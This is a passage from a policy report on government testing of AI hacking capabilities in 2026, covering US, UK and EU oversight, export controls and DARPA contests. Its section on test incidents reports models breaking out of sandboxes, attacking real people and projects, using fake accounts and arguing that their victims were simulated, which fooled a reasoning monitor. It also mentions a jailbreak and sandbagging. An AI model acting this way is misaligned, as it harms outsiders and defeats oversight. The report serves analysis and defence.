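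The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, said the voluntary scheme could miss a dangerous model if a major developer declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or 30 days was too short. It also warned that collecting sensitive details about models and flaws in federal systems would give hackers an attractive target. Some of the order's tasks resemble those in an order that President Biden signed in October 2023 and Trump rescinded in January 2025, so the government was partly rebuilding what it had dropped.

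### The framework nobody can read

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The administration kept the contents secret and would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

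CBS News later reported that the framework was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company had submitted its Astra model for review and that the process was productive.

Secrecy keeps the test questions useful, but it's less clear why the list of participants has to be secret. Without the list, Congress cannot tell whether any company has stayed out, and the freedom to stay out is the main weakness of a voluntary scheme.

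### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same new model on 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a few partners for defensive work. The US government and AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

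On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it disobeyed. Lutnick did not explain in the letter why the restrictions were necessary, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

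Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account of the cause. Amazon researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 past its safeguards and get it to identify several software flaws. For one flaw, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Many weaker models found the same flaws, and all eight models that Anthropic tested on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, its small model from the previous year.

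If this is right, it was a false alarm, because the Amazon researchers had found a real flaw in the safeguards but what they got the model to produce was already available elsewhere. Anthropic had a strong interest in reaching that conclusion. Still, its claim is specific, and the government could have checked it quickly by running the same prompts on a few older models before sending the letter. Such a test costs far less than shutting down a commercial product.

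The role of the government's own testers is much less clear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export controls, told a House committee in July that the decision was based on an evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call. S&P Global (2026) reported that when asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI. He also said that other departments had not reviewed the decision and hadn't needed to.

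Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* suggests, by contrast, that CAISI's evaluations had little influence. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed its director, Chris Fall, on what the model could do. But the outcome depended on a struggle among people close to the president, including his chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and a former AI adviser. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

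These accounts can all be true. CAISI may have supplied an assessment that Kessler's superiors cited but gave little weight. Since CAISI's assessment isn't public, nobody outside the government can check whether it supported the restriction. Politics may also have mattered, because Anthropic was already in conflict with part of the government. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

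The government allowed a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted harmless programming work more often.

Under the restriction, defenders lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, although it existed mainly to help them find flaws. They could still use older models. The letter was meant to keep a dangerous capability from adversaries, but as worded it also cut off AISI, whose British staff are foreign nationals. AISI is the allied institute with the most experience in measuring that capability.

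The episode also exposed a missing threshold. Governments have scores for how well a model can hack, but no agreed measure of how serious a hole in its safeguards is. Anthropic has started drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score four things:

- How far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- How many kinds of attack it works for.
- How much effort it takes to turn it into an attack.
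- How easily someone could discover it.

The Amazon technique would have scored very low on the first, based on Anthropic's evidence. A scale like this would have helped Lutnick in June, but governments should be wary of adopting one that the companies wrote to judge their own products.

### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had shown the government its plans for GPT-5.6, and on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners, about 20 according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026). Altman reportedly told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer" (IBTimes UK, *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed*).

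The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6* quotes him as saying that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but that he disliked the government picking the customers. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* argues that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others. This is a fair objection if the approved group is small, since twenty organisations can't include many hospitals.

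The Commerce Department cleared the model for general release in early July, after less than two weeks. CAISI ran the additional tests, and OpenAI sent specialists to Washington to answer technical questions, according to Outlook Business' *US Gives Green Light to OpenAI's GPT-5.6*. Transformer counts this as another decision in which CAISI had only a minor role. Perhaps CAISI ran the tests while others decided what to do about the results.

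This case was much closer to the original idea than the Fable case, since officials tested the model before general release and then allowed the release. But because the findings are secret, the public can't tell whether the tests led OpenAI to fix something or found nothing and only delayed the release. Two weeks is also too short for most defenders to install patches.

### How voluntary is it?

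After the controls on Anthropic ended, Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). The word "approve" is hard to reconcile with the spirit of section 3(c), although the department was acting under export law, not the order.

Kessler was more direct at the July hearing, where Representative Ami Bera asked him what would make the next company come forward. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had tools to limit a model's spread if they didn't follow the order's pathway. So a developer can decline the voluntary tests, but it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) also describes the scheme as voluntary in form, but notes that it sets up an extensive system for reviewing models.

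This gives the US government more power over American models than the order appears to give it, and the government can use that power within a day. But companies cannot know in advance what will lead the government to use it. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly made policy through private letters to individual companies. Anthropic itself wants the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and a technical basis.

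As the dispute ended, the company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, computing power, and reports on misuse before they are published. This would be a real improvement in access, but these are one company's commitments. A government that wanted the same from every developer would have to ask each of them or pass a law.

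### What happened to CAISI

As demand for testing grew, the American testing centre was losing its leaders and communicating less with the public. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His replacement, Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

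In May, without explanation, the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about the new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The halt can't have been complete, because a joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the British came out on 23 July. The exception may have been made because the model was Chinese and the British were involved. In August members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

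The centre is also small. Press accounts of how it compares with AISI differ, but they are easier to reconcile than they look:

| Source | CAISI's yearly funding | AISI's funding compared with CAISI's | Implied figure for AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | About $15 million | Almost six times | Just under $90 million |
| ABC News | $10 million | About eight times | About $80 million |

Both sources start from the $10 million that Congress provides. Transformer adds $5 million, this year's half of a $10 million loan from a government technology fund. The sources therefore roughly agree on AISI's budget, and most of the difference comes from whether they count the loan. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

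Congress has considered strengthening CAISI. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee worked on in late June, would write the centre's duties into law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that the House's spending rules then allowed. A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, would authorise $100 million, move the centre out of NIST and let it license private auditors, whom leading AI companies would have to hire but not obey. A legal basis seems the most urgent of these changes. More money would pay for better tests, but under present law nobody in the government or the companies has to act on the results.

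In mid-2026 CAISI was close to what Whittlestone and Clark had feared, a measurement body with no connection to decision-makers. It had skilled staff and access to models, but its work seems to have had little influence on the most consequential decision any government had made about an AI model. It also had the wrong kind of information, though this was hardly CAISI's fault. In June officials needed to know whether one particular trick gave attackers anything new, which a general capability score can't show.

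### The Super Intelligence Force

The centre's connection to decision-makers then changed. On 29 September Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, probably as a result. By November officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press.

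A closer link could solve the problem Whittlestone and Clark described, and some people quoted in the report hope it will bring the centre more prominence and money. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings. Outsiders would struggle to notice this because the centre has largely stopped publishing.

On 4 October Trump also announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report would be due at the beginning of February 2027. The force's charter includes a review of how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

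The review of incident reporting could fill a gap, because many of the warnings of 2025 and 2026 came from companies that chose when to issue them. But the Force's stated purpose is to keep America ahead in AI. The four leaders Trump named come from intelligence, consumer protection, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, and none comes from the Commerce Department, where the testers work.

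A few days earlier, AI companies had agreed to a voluntary pact at the White House. They promised to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking into other systems in unintended ways, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. As of early November, the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping these promises.

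### Britain

AISI has no legal power over AI companies either, but it has kept its staff and budget and continues to publish. According to Transformer, OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. This suggests that companies act on AISI's work, but it isn't a fair comparison of the two institutes, because CAISI may have reported weaknesses privately, especially those from tests in classified facilities.

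AISI's results also reach people who can use them, which is the connection Whittlestone and Clark describe. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which advises British organisations on defence, and one of its senior staff, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI. When AISI became worried about models that companies use internally, its leaders wrote to the prime minister.

It is less clear what the connection has achieved. AISI can advise a minister that a model is dangerous, but no British law lets the minister stop an American company from releasing it, and Anthropic reportedly declined twice in the autumn to submit models. AISI's strongest influence may be on defenders. It can warn British organisations that AI can now break into a hardened network without needing anyone's permission to do so, and the warning is worth giving even if the model's developer disagrees.

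### The European Union

The European Union has the legal powers that Britain and the United States lack. Its AI Act, which became law in 2024, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. A model is presumed to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

The European Commission can evaluate such a model itself when a company's documents are not enough or when the Commission wants to investigate risks across the EU. It can demand access to the model, including its source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. If the company refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

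The law also lets a panel of independent scientists send the Commission a formal warning, called a "qualified alert", when it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level. The alert can lead to an evaluation. This is probably the closest any law comes to what Clark described in 2018, because it specifies who raises the alarm, who receives it and what the recipient may do.

These powers were scheduled to take effect on 2 August 2026, a day after the deadline for the secret American framework. The Commission therefore could not have used them when Mythos Preview appeared in April or during the disputes of June and July, and the events of that spring provide little evidence of how well they work. Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

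A right to evaluate a model is also of little use without people who can do it well. AISI needed years of practice and five months of work on a single simulated network to get its latest result. The Act's duties mostly apply to models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a model that a company uses only inside its American offices.

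## Can contests and tests create the danger they look for?

In testimony in 2018, Clark recommended contests because they speed up research. Clark also wanted AI developers to think twice before releasing anything that others could easily misuse, and to look at their own work as an attacker would. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge followed the advice about contests much more closely than the advice about misuse. It paid teams to build programs that find software flaws, then required the finalists to give those programs away.

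Tests can do harm more directly. In July 2026, a model that AISI was testing tried to get malicious code into a real software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test.

### Do prizes speed up hacking?

The top three teams in the final won $4 million, $3 million and $1.5 million, on top of the $14 million DARPA had given the finalists a year earlier. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in credits for their models, according to DARPA. The money and credits surely led the teams to build better programs than they would have otherwise. It is less clear that the competition has made attackers more capable.

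Much of the ability came from products that AI companies were developing anyway. DARPA had already paid for work on automated attack and defence in 2016, but Zhang and colleagues note that those teams had no language models. The prize-winning engineering also added less than one might infer from the totals. Zhang and colleagues tried two simple agents on the planted flaws, and one of them, Claude Code, correctly patched 33, compared with 43 for the seven contest systems together. Claude Code's task was easier, though, because it started from a working proof of each flaw.

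Commercial progress since then has been far larger than any traceable to the contest. Two of the finalists' systems later found a total of 87 flaws, while Microsoft fixed 1,235 in a single monthly release. Epoch AI describes a gigantic spike in the flaws found by companies that had Mythos Preview, though it isn't sure how much better the model was at finding them than its predecessors. The clearer advance was in writing exploits that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, for which the AI Cyber Challenge gave no points.

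The best evidence for the worry is the contest's effect on people. Carney said members of the security community had gone from AI sceptics to advocates and adopters since the launch. Researchers who change their minds may keep working on the problem long after the prize money is gone, and criminals can read the results too. Nobody has measured this effect. If it brought hacking ability forward by one month, the tasks attackers' programs could finish at any given date would be about 16% longer, assuming task length doubles every 4.7 months. One month would matter, but it is short compared with the eight or nine months by which hospitals already miss the deadline.

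DARPA tried to encourage defence by making a patch worth three times as many points as proving a flaw. Before penalties, the seven teams earned 42% of their points from patches and 29% from proofs, with most of the rest coming from linking the two. But a team usually has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Only three systems tried to write patches without a proof, and their makers limited the number of these submissions because wrong patches lost points. Six of the seven teams used language models to look for flaws or prove them. In the real software, the systems found 18 flaws that had not been planted and supplied patches for 11.

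The scoring therefore led teams to build more repair tools, but probably not fewer tools for finding flaws. Organisers who wanted to encourage only defence could give every team the proofs and score only the repairs. But they would then learn little about how well AI finds flaws, which they need to know for an early warning.

The worry is stronger for a prize like the Pentagon's $100 million contest for systems that command autonomous vehicles. These systems probably have few commercial buyers, so government money could do much more to speed up their development.

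### Who uses the tools afterwards?

DARPA released four of the seven systems on the day it announced the winners and promised to release the other three within weeks. Its director, Stephen Winchell, said the technology would give defenders an advantage.

Maintainers have confirmed about half of the 87 later flaws. This is a solid benefit, but the finalists seem to have done most of that work themselves, so it is weak evidence about whether hospitals or utilities have adopted the tools. Some of the confirmed flaws may also remain unfixed.

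Attackers don't publish a similar count. Security researchers get credit for announcing what they find, while criminals using the same program have good reason to keep quiet, so documented cases would favour defenders even if misuse were common. Attackers are evidently willing to use free AI agents, as they did against Taiwan's government in August 2026. It is therefore more useful to ask what the release gave attackers that they could not easily have got elsewhere.

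There are several reasons to think it was fairly little:

- The systems stop once they have made a program crash, which leaves an attacker with most of the work still to do.
- They need the source code and a way to feed inputs to it, so they are much less useful against commercial software whose code is secret.
- Maintainers can run them on a change before publishing it, while outsiders have to wait until afterwards.
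- They are not very hard to imitate. AI wrote over 90% of the code of Fuzzing Brain's system, which came fourth.

However, anyone who has one of these programs can connect it to a newer model, so it may become more dangerous without further work by its makers. Open-weight models also catch up with closed ones so quickly that an attacker would soon not need a commercial account.

On balance, releasing the systems was reasonable, because they repair flaws as well as find them and the alternatives were improving quickly. It would have been better to give them to maintainers of important software a few months before everyone else, so that the maintainers could search their own code first. The same argument would not justify releasing a program that writes working exploits for real software.

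### What should testers publish?

Publishing a score helps defenders decide how urgently to prepare, and it gives attackers little except a hint about which model to try. Publishing the tasks is riskier, because training on them could ruin the test and make models better at hacking. The tester's tools may be the most dangerous thing to publish. For instance, attackers could have used the program that AISI improved in its elicitation work to run similar attacks for roughly an eighth of the price.

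In October 2026, AISI published a study of whether coding agents can recreate biological AI tools from limited published information. If they can, restricting access to a tool does little once the paper describing it is public. AISI also studied protein models that anyone can download. Leaving dangerous material out of their training data was an effective safeguard, but further training by someone else might undo it. The case for secrecy is stronger in biology than in computer security because people can't be protected against a new virus as quickly as software can be patched.

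Too much secrecy also does harm. While the US testing centre withholds its regular assessments, a hospital can't learn from them that it needs to act quickly, and nobody outside the government can dispute a bad result.

Testers could publish the score, the number of attempts, the computing budget and the safeguards they removed, and let an independent reviewer see the rest. Anthropic has agreed to something similar for its own accidents. It is giving METR access to its test transcripts for an initial eight weeks and allowing employees to share confidential information with METR's investigators. It also published the full transcript of its most worrying incident so that others could check its analysis. That is unusually open, but the transcript also shows how an AI model got into real systems, so publishing one makes sense only after the organisations affected have had time to fix what went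 wrong.

### Tests that reached real systems

In late July 2026, AISI ran seven models 122 times to compare two simulated networks. The models had open internet access, and the developers' filters against hacking were switched off. In 10 of those runs, the models took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none.

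In the most serious case, Mythos 5 failed to solve the task as intended and wrongly concluded that an unrelated software project belonged to the network it was meant to attack (Infobae, *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real*, 2026). It submitted malicious code to the project, then used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused to accept it. AISI (2026) found that the incident had caused no real-world harm, though in its first report it mentioned some limited effects and admitted that several attempts had come close to succeeding. But a volunteer had to deal with a campaign of deception that a government test had set off, which seems worth counting as a small harm.

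AISI's general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and AISI stopped the tests within about an hour. The score alone would not have revealed the problem, because the model ran out of time and the run would have counted as a failure. In Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*, Sayash Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, similarly criticises older tests of AI agents for checking only the final result, such as whether an agent had booked a flight.

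Anthropic's own tests did more damage. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in tests built by an outside partner. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it available.

Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other people's accounts and stopped after concluding that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task.

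Anthropic, one of the companies with the most experience of testing models, did not discover until August 2026 that Opus 4.6 had broken into someone else's systems during a test in January. It had missed the incident because its first search of about 141,000 transcripts left out some tests with internet access. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

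The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face escaped a supposedly isolated test through an unknown flaw and also compromised accounts on four other services, according to Thubron in *Anthropic AI went rogue during a cyber test*. On 2 September, another OpenAI research model briefly got onto the internet through a configuration error. Singh reports in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* that by late October the company had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

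The law firm Lowenstein warns that lumping the summer's incidents together would lead to the wrong remedies, because different controls had failed.

| Tests | What failed | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | AISI allowed open internet access and had no live monitoring of the test | Limits on internet access, live monitoring, and checks that models can solve the task as intended |
| Anthropic, four incidents | A configuration error left the internet open | Monitors that block actions live, better isolation, and requirements for outside partners |
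| OpenAI, Hugging Face | The models found a way out of the isolated test | A broad review of what its models had done |
| OpenAI, September | A configuration error gave a model limited internet access | No internet access while training its leading models, and a search for other ways out |

The changes do not guarantee safety. OpenAI resumed training with additional safeguards, but three weeks later, on 22 October, METR and the research group Redwood Research said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems.

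### Could testers just tell the model to behave?

AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it was not clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. In some runs, an error in the task description also led the model to conclude that it could not succeed within the rules. Clear instructions and solvable tasks would probably have prevented some of the attacks, but later experiments suggest they would not have prevented all of them.

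Anthropic replayed the incident from a point just before the attack on the software project. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models (Kumari, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*). Infobae reports that adding an explicit warning about harm to real people before the attack cut Mythos 5's rate to 13%. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped on its own in 2% of replays, or 5% when the researchers inserted clear evidence that the developers were real.

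When AISI researchers edited the model's summary of its work so far to make clear that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, the attack rate did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. The two teams used different wording and simulations, which may explain why a warning helped in the other experiment but not in this one. Testers can't safely rely on a remedy this sensitive to details.

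*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also found that the model often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. It frequently justified its actions with invalid arguments that the people were simulated. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

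Such arguments can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic tested a new type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning after the event. It would have missed the malicious package because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. The monitors that block actions live reliably caught this behaviour. Newer models behave better, but Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30% of the time in Anthropic's simulation of the package incident, down from about 80% for Mythos 5. So the test environment has to be safe even when the model misbehaves.

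US agencies now give much the same advice. On 16 October, CAISSI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for companies and institutes that train or test highly capable agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. The agencies recommend giving agents access only to approved parts of the internet through a monitored gateway, planning how to shut them down, and sharing details of near misses. They also recommend that organisations restart testing only when senior leaders accept the risk.

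Real attackers have internet access, so a test without it may understate what a model could do for them. Access to a short list of approved sites seems a good compromise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests, yet AISI reported its most alarming result, the break-ins to Zero Energy, in December.

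Accidents also use up warning time. After the July incident, AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests and could resume most of its work about nine weeks later, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Nine weeks is a third to a half of the time that open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. If the length of hacking tasks that models can finish doubles every 4.7 months, it grows by more than a third in nine weeks. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic also paused some outside tests. Spending on safer test environments therefore protects the warning system as well as the public.

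### What attackers gain for what officials learn

Contests and tests differ greatly in how much they help attackers relative to how much a government learns from them. The table roughly ranks them by this ratio, lowest first.

| Design | What officials learn | What attackers gain |
|---|---|---|
| Test of an open-weight model that is already public, in a sealed environment | What anyone can now do | Almost nothing, because they already have the model |
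| Sealed test of an unreleased model, with private tasks and a published score | What attackers may be able to do in some months | Almost nothing, unless the tasks or tools leak |
| Contest in repairing flaws that the organisers supply | How well AI fixes software | Little |
| Contest in finding and repairing flaws, with the tools released | A lower bound on how well AI finds flaws | A free program that finds flaws |
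| Contest in attacking real software, with the tools released | How close AI is to carrying out real attacks | A free program that attacks |

Internet access adds a separate risk to any of these, because the people harmed may be outsiders even if no attacker learns anything.

The best way to measure the offence-defence balance is a contest in which attackers score for damaging realistic systems. If it were run like DARPA's, with large prizes and free release of the tools, it would have the worst trade-off of any option in the table. Most of the help to attackers comes from the prizes and the release, and neither is needed for the measurement. An agency could instead pay teams a fixed fee to run existing models in a sealed network, keep the attack programs secret and publish only how much damage teams caused with each budget. This version would probably attract fewer inventive teams and so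 underestimate the best attackers. The agency would also hold a collection of working attack programs that foreign intelligence services would want to steal.

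## Should the state do the watching?

A government that wants its own warning of dangerous AI needs private test tasks, attack tools and, ideally, access to unreleased models. Many people would rather leave this work to the companies or to independent testers. Some of the usual arguments for giving it to the state apply to any independent tester.

### The case for government

Companies have reasons to understate danger. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers compete on capability and speed while also judging whether their own systems are too risky to release. This pressures safety teams to narrow their tests or approve a model early. Close-knit teams can also talk themselves out of their doubts without meaning to deceive anyone. The research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as open questions whether companies would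 tell the government about a frightening result and how to stop them from *sandbagging*, or deliberately scoring low on tests for dangerous abilities.

This is a good reason to want an outside tester, but the tester could be a non-profit. Brundage and colleagues themselves conclude that private auditors should do most of the auditing.

A more specific argument for testing by the state is that it has classified knowledge. In its June 2026 blueprint for a federal AI law, OpenAI says the US government has capabilities that "no private company can replicate", including secret intelligence and expertise in weapons. A tester who knows how a hostile state breaks into power companies can build a test around that method. But getting the intelligence to the testers may be harder than gathering it. Khan (2026) notes in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on the blueprint, that the agencies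 lack workable arrangements for clearances and data sharing.

A public body can also compare all developers on one scale. In *Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark (2025) gave Congress an example of why this matters. Some public tests suggested that an updated version of DeepSeek's R1 was close to the best American models, but Anthropic's private tests put it about six months behind. On tests about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens, it scored about 22 out of 100, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored over 80. Clark concluded that the government should design and run such tests. His example also supports this for a reason he may not have intended. Anthropic was grading a competitor while asking for export controls on that competitor's country, so the same scores would be more convincing from a government office with no commercial interest in them.

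Finally, people who measure AI learn enough to advise on it. Whittlestone and Clark expected in-house testers to help other parts of government with fast-moving technology, and wanted the state to keep the core data and tools even when it hired outsiders. Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, suggested starting with just one policy manager and two experts, who would pass what they learned to regulators and security advisers. This seems the strongest argument for having the state do the measuring itself, since hired auditors take their knowledge with them when they leave.

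### Officials may watch for the wrong things

Howell (2024), in *Who Will Monitor the AI Monitors?*, argues that companies always know far more than the officials who oversee them, and that even AI developers are still learning what they have built. Howell borrows the economist Frank Knight's distinction between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they can't. The EU's AI Act uses the word "risk" 767 times, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI used it 101 times. The order never mentioned uncertainty, and the Act mentions only legal uncertainty. In Howell's view, both depend on companies being able to identify the dangers beforehand, so officials end up checking paperwork.

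Some evidence supports this worry. CNAS (2025) describes the US government as trying to catch up with a handful of companies that have most of the expertise. AISI's experts wrongly expected their Zero Energy network to resist every model released in 2026. Officials also choose what to look for. The Congressional Research Service notes that Executive Order 14409 continues a shift in focus from AI safety, such as whether systems follow human values, to security threats such as cyberattacks. Models that misbehave without any attacker's help, as several did in the tests of summer 2026, could therefore get too little attention.

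But if developers don't understand their own systems either, leaving the watching to them won't solve the problem. Howell's criticism also fits risk-management plans better than tests, because a plan can list only the dangers its author has thought of, while a test can surprise the tester, as Zero Energy did. And governments can hire people who know the technology. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead work on aligning models at OpenAI, according to Transformer.

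As a remedy, Howell sensibly proposes monitors who understand how firms and industries work as well as how AI works. An expert in hacking may not know why a hospital takes 491 days to install a patch.

### Testing may become licensing

A voluntary test can become compulsory in practice without a new law. Ropes & Gray warns that the order's review periods, trusted partners and clearinghouse for software flaws "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the order a step in the right direction but said its vague criteria could let the government use it as a weapon against companies (The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers*). The objection also gets support from Barnett, who favours strong controls and writes that the infrastructure needed to steer or slow AI development is largely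 the same as that needed to halt it.

However, Barnett is mainly describing the monitoring of chips and training runs. A hacking score doesn't let anyone stop a company from training a model. When the US government forced two Anthropic models off the market in June 2026, it relied on export law and had not yet finished its testing framework. Ending the tests would have left the government with that power and removed evidence that might have restrained its use.

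It makes more sense to limit what officials can do with a result. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that reviewing models before release is reasonable but wants published thresholds, written reasons and a right of appeal to another authority. Export rules for encryption provide a precedent. For decades, the government published the key lengths that triggered controls while keeping its assessment methods secret. De Mooy also wants a maximum review period, after which the company may release the model unless officials invoke some other legal power.

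OpenAI's blueprint contains a similar deadline, which Khan treats as a weakness. CAISI would have to evaluate every leading model before release, but a developer could go ahead if CAISI didn't finish in time. A deadline protects companies from officials who stall, but it can also let a dangerous model through when a small office is overworked. The government should probably keep the deadline and pay for enough testers to meet it.

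Some people want licensing, so they would not see this as an objection. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release that fails its tests, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

### Nobody outside can check the results

The order provides for a classified benchmark. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, objects that it requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Drug approvals and vehicle safety rules, by contrast, leave records that courts, journalists or independent experts can eventually examine. Many security professionals at companies that run critical infrastructure won't learn the results. This is the most serious part of the objection for an early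 warning system, because they would have to act on the warning.

The government has also resisted requests for information. The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued for documents about the testing framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

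Secrecy keeps the test tasks useful, and Hickok accepts that it also stops adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect. Neither is a reason to withhold how many models were reviewed, how long each review took or what officials decided. De Mooy wants the government to publish that information every year and to announce promptly when a review leads to a restriction. Scientists who have security clearances but no role in officials' decisions could check the tasks.

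### An administration can silence its testers

Secrecy also makes it easier to hide interference. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. As a civilian agency, CAISI had been able to share its findings with the public and other researchers, but analysts thought this was unlikely to continue if security agencies gained more control. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a matter for secret executive decisions overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

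Moving the tests to private organisations wouldn't remove this problem, because AI companies can limit an outside evaluator's access or stop working with it. A legislature can at least question a public body, as Congress did in August. De Mooy suggests that a missed report should trigger a duty to notify Congress or an inspector general, and that the scheme should expire after repeated failures unless Congress renews it.

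Such a law would make it harder to withhold a report, but officials could still pressure scientists to soften one. Testing by a second government would guard against that better. If AISI gets access to the same model, an American official who dislikes a finding can't edit AISI's version of it.

### Flaws, company secrets and privacy

An intelligence agency can use a software flaw to spy only until someone fixes it. The NSA might therefore keep quiet about a valuable flaw that a model finds during a test. This argument is based on incentives, and no documented case from the new testing supports it.

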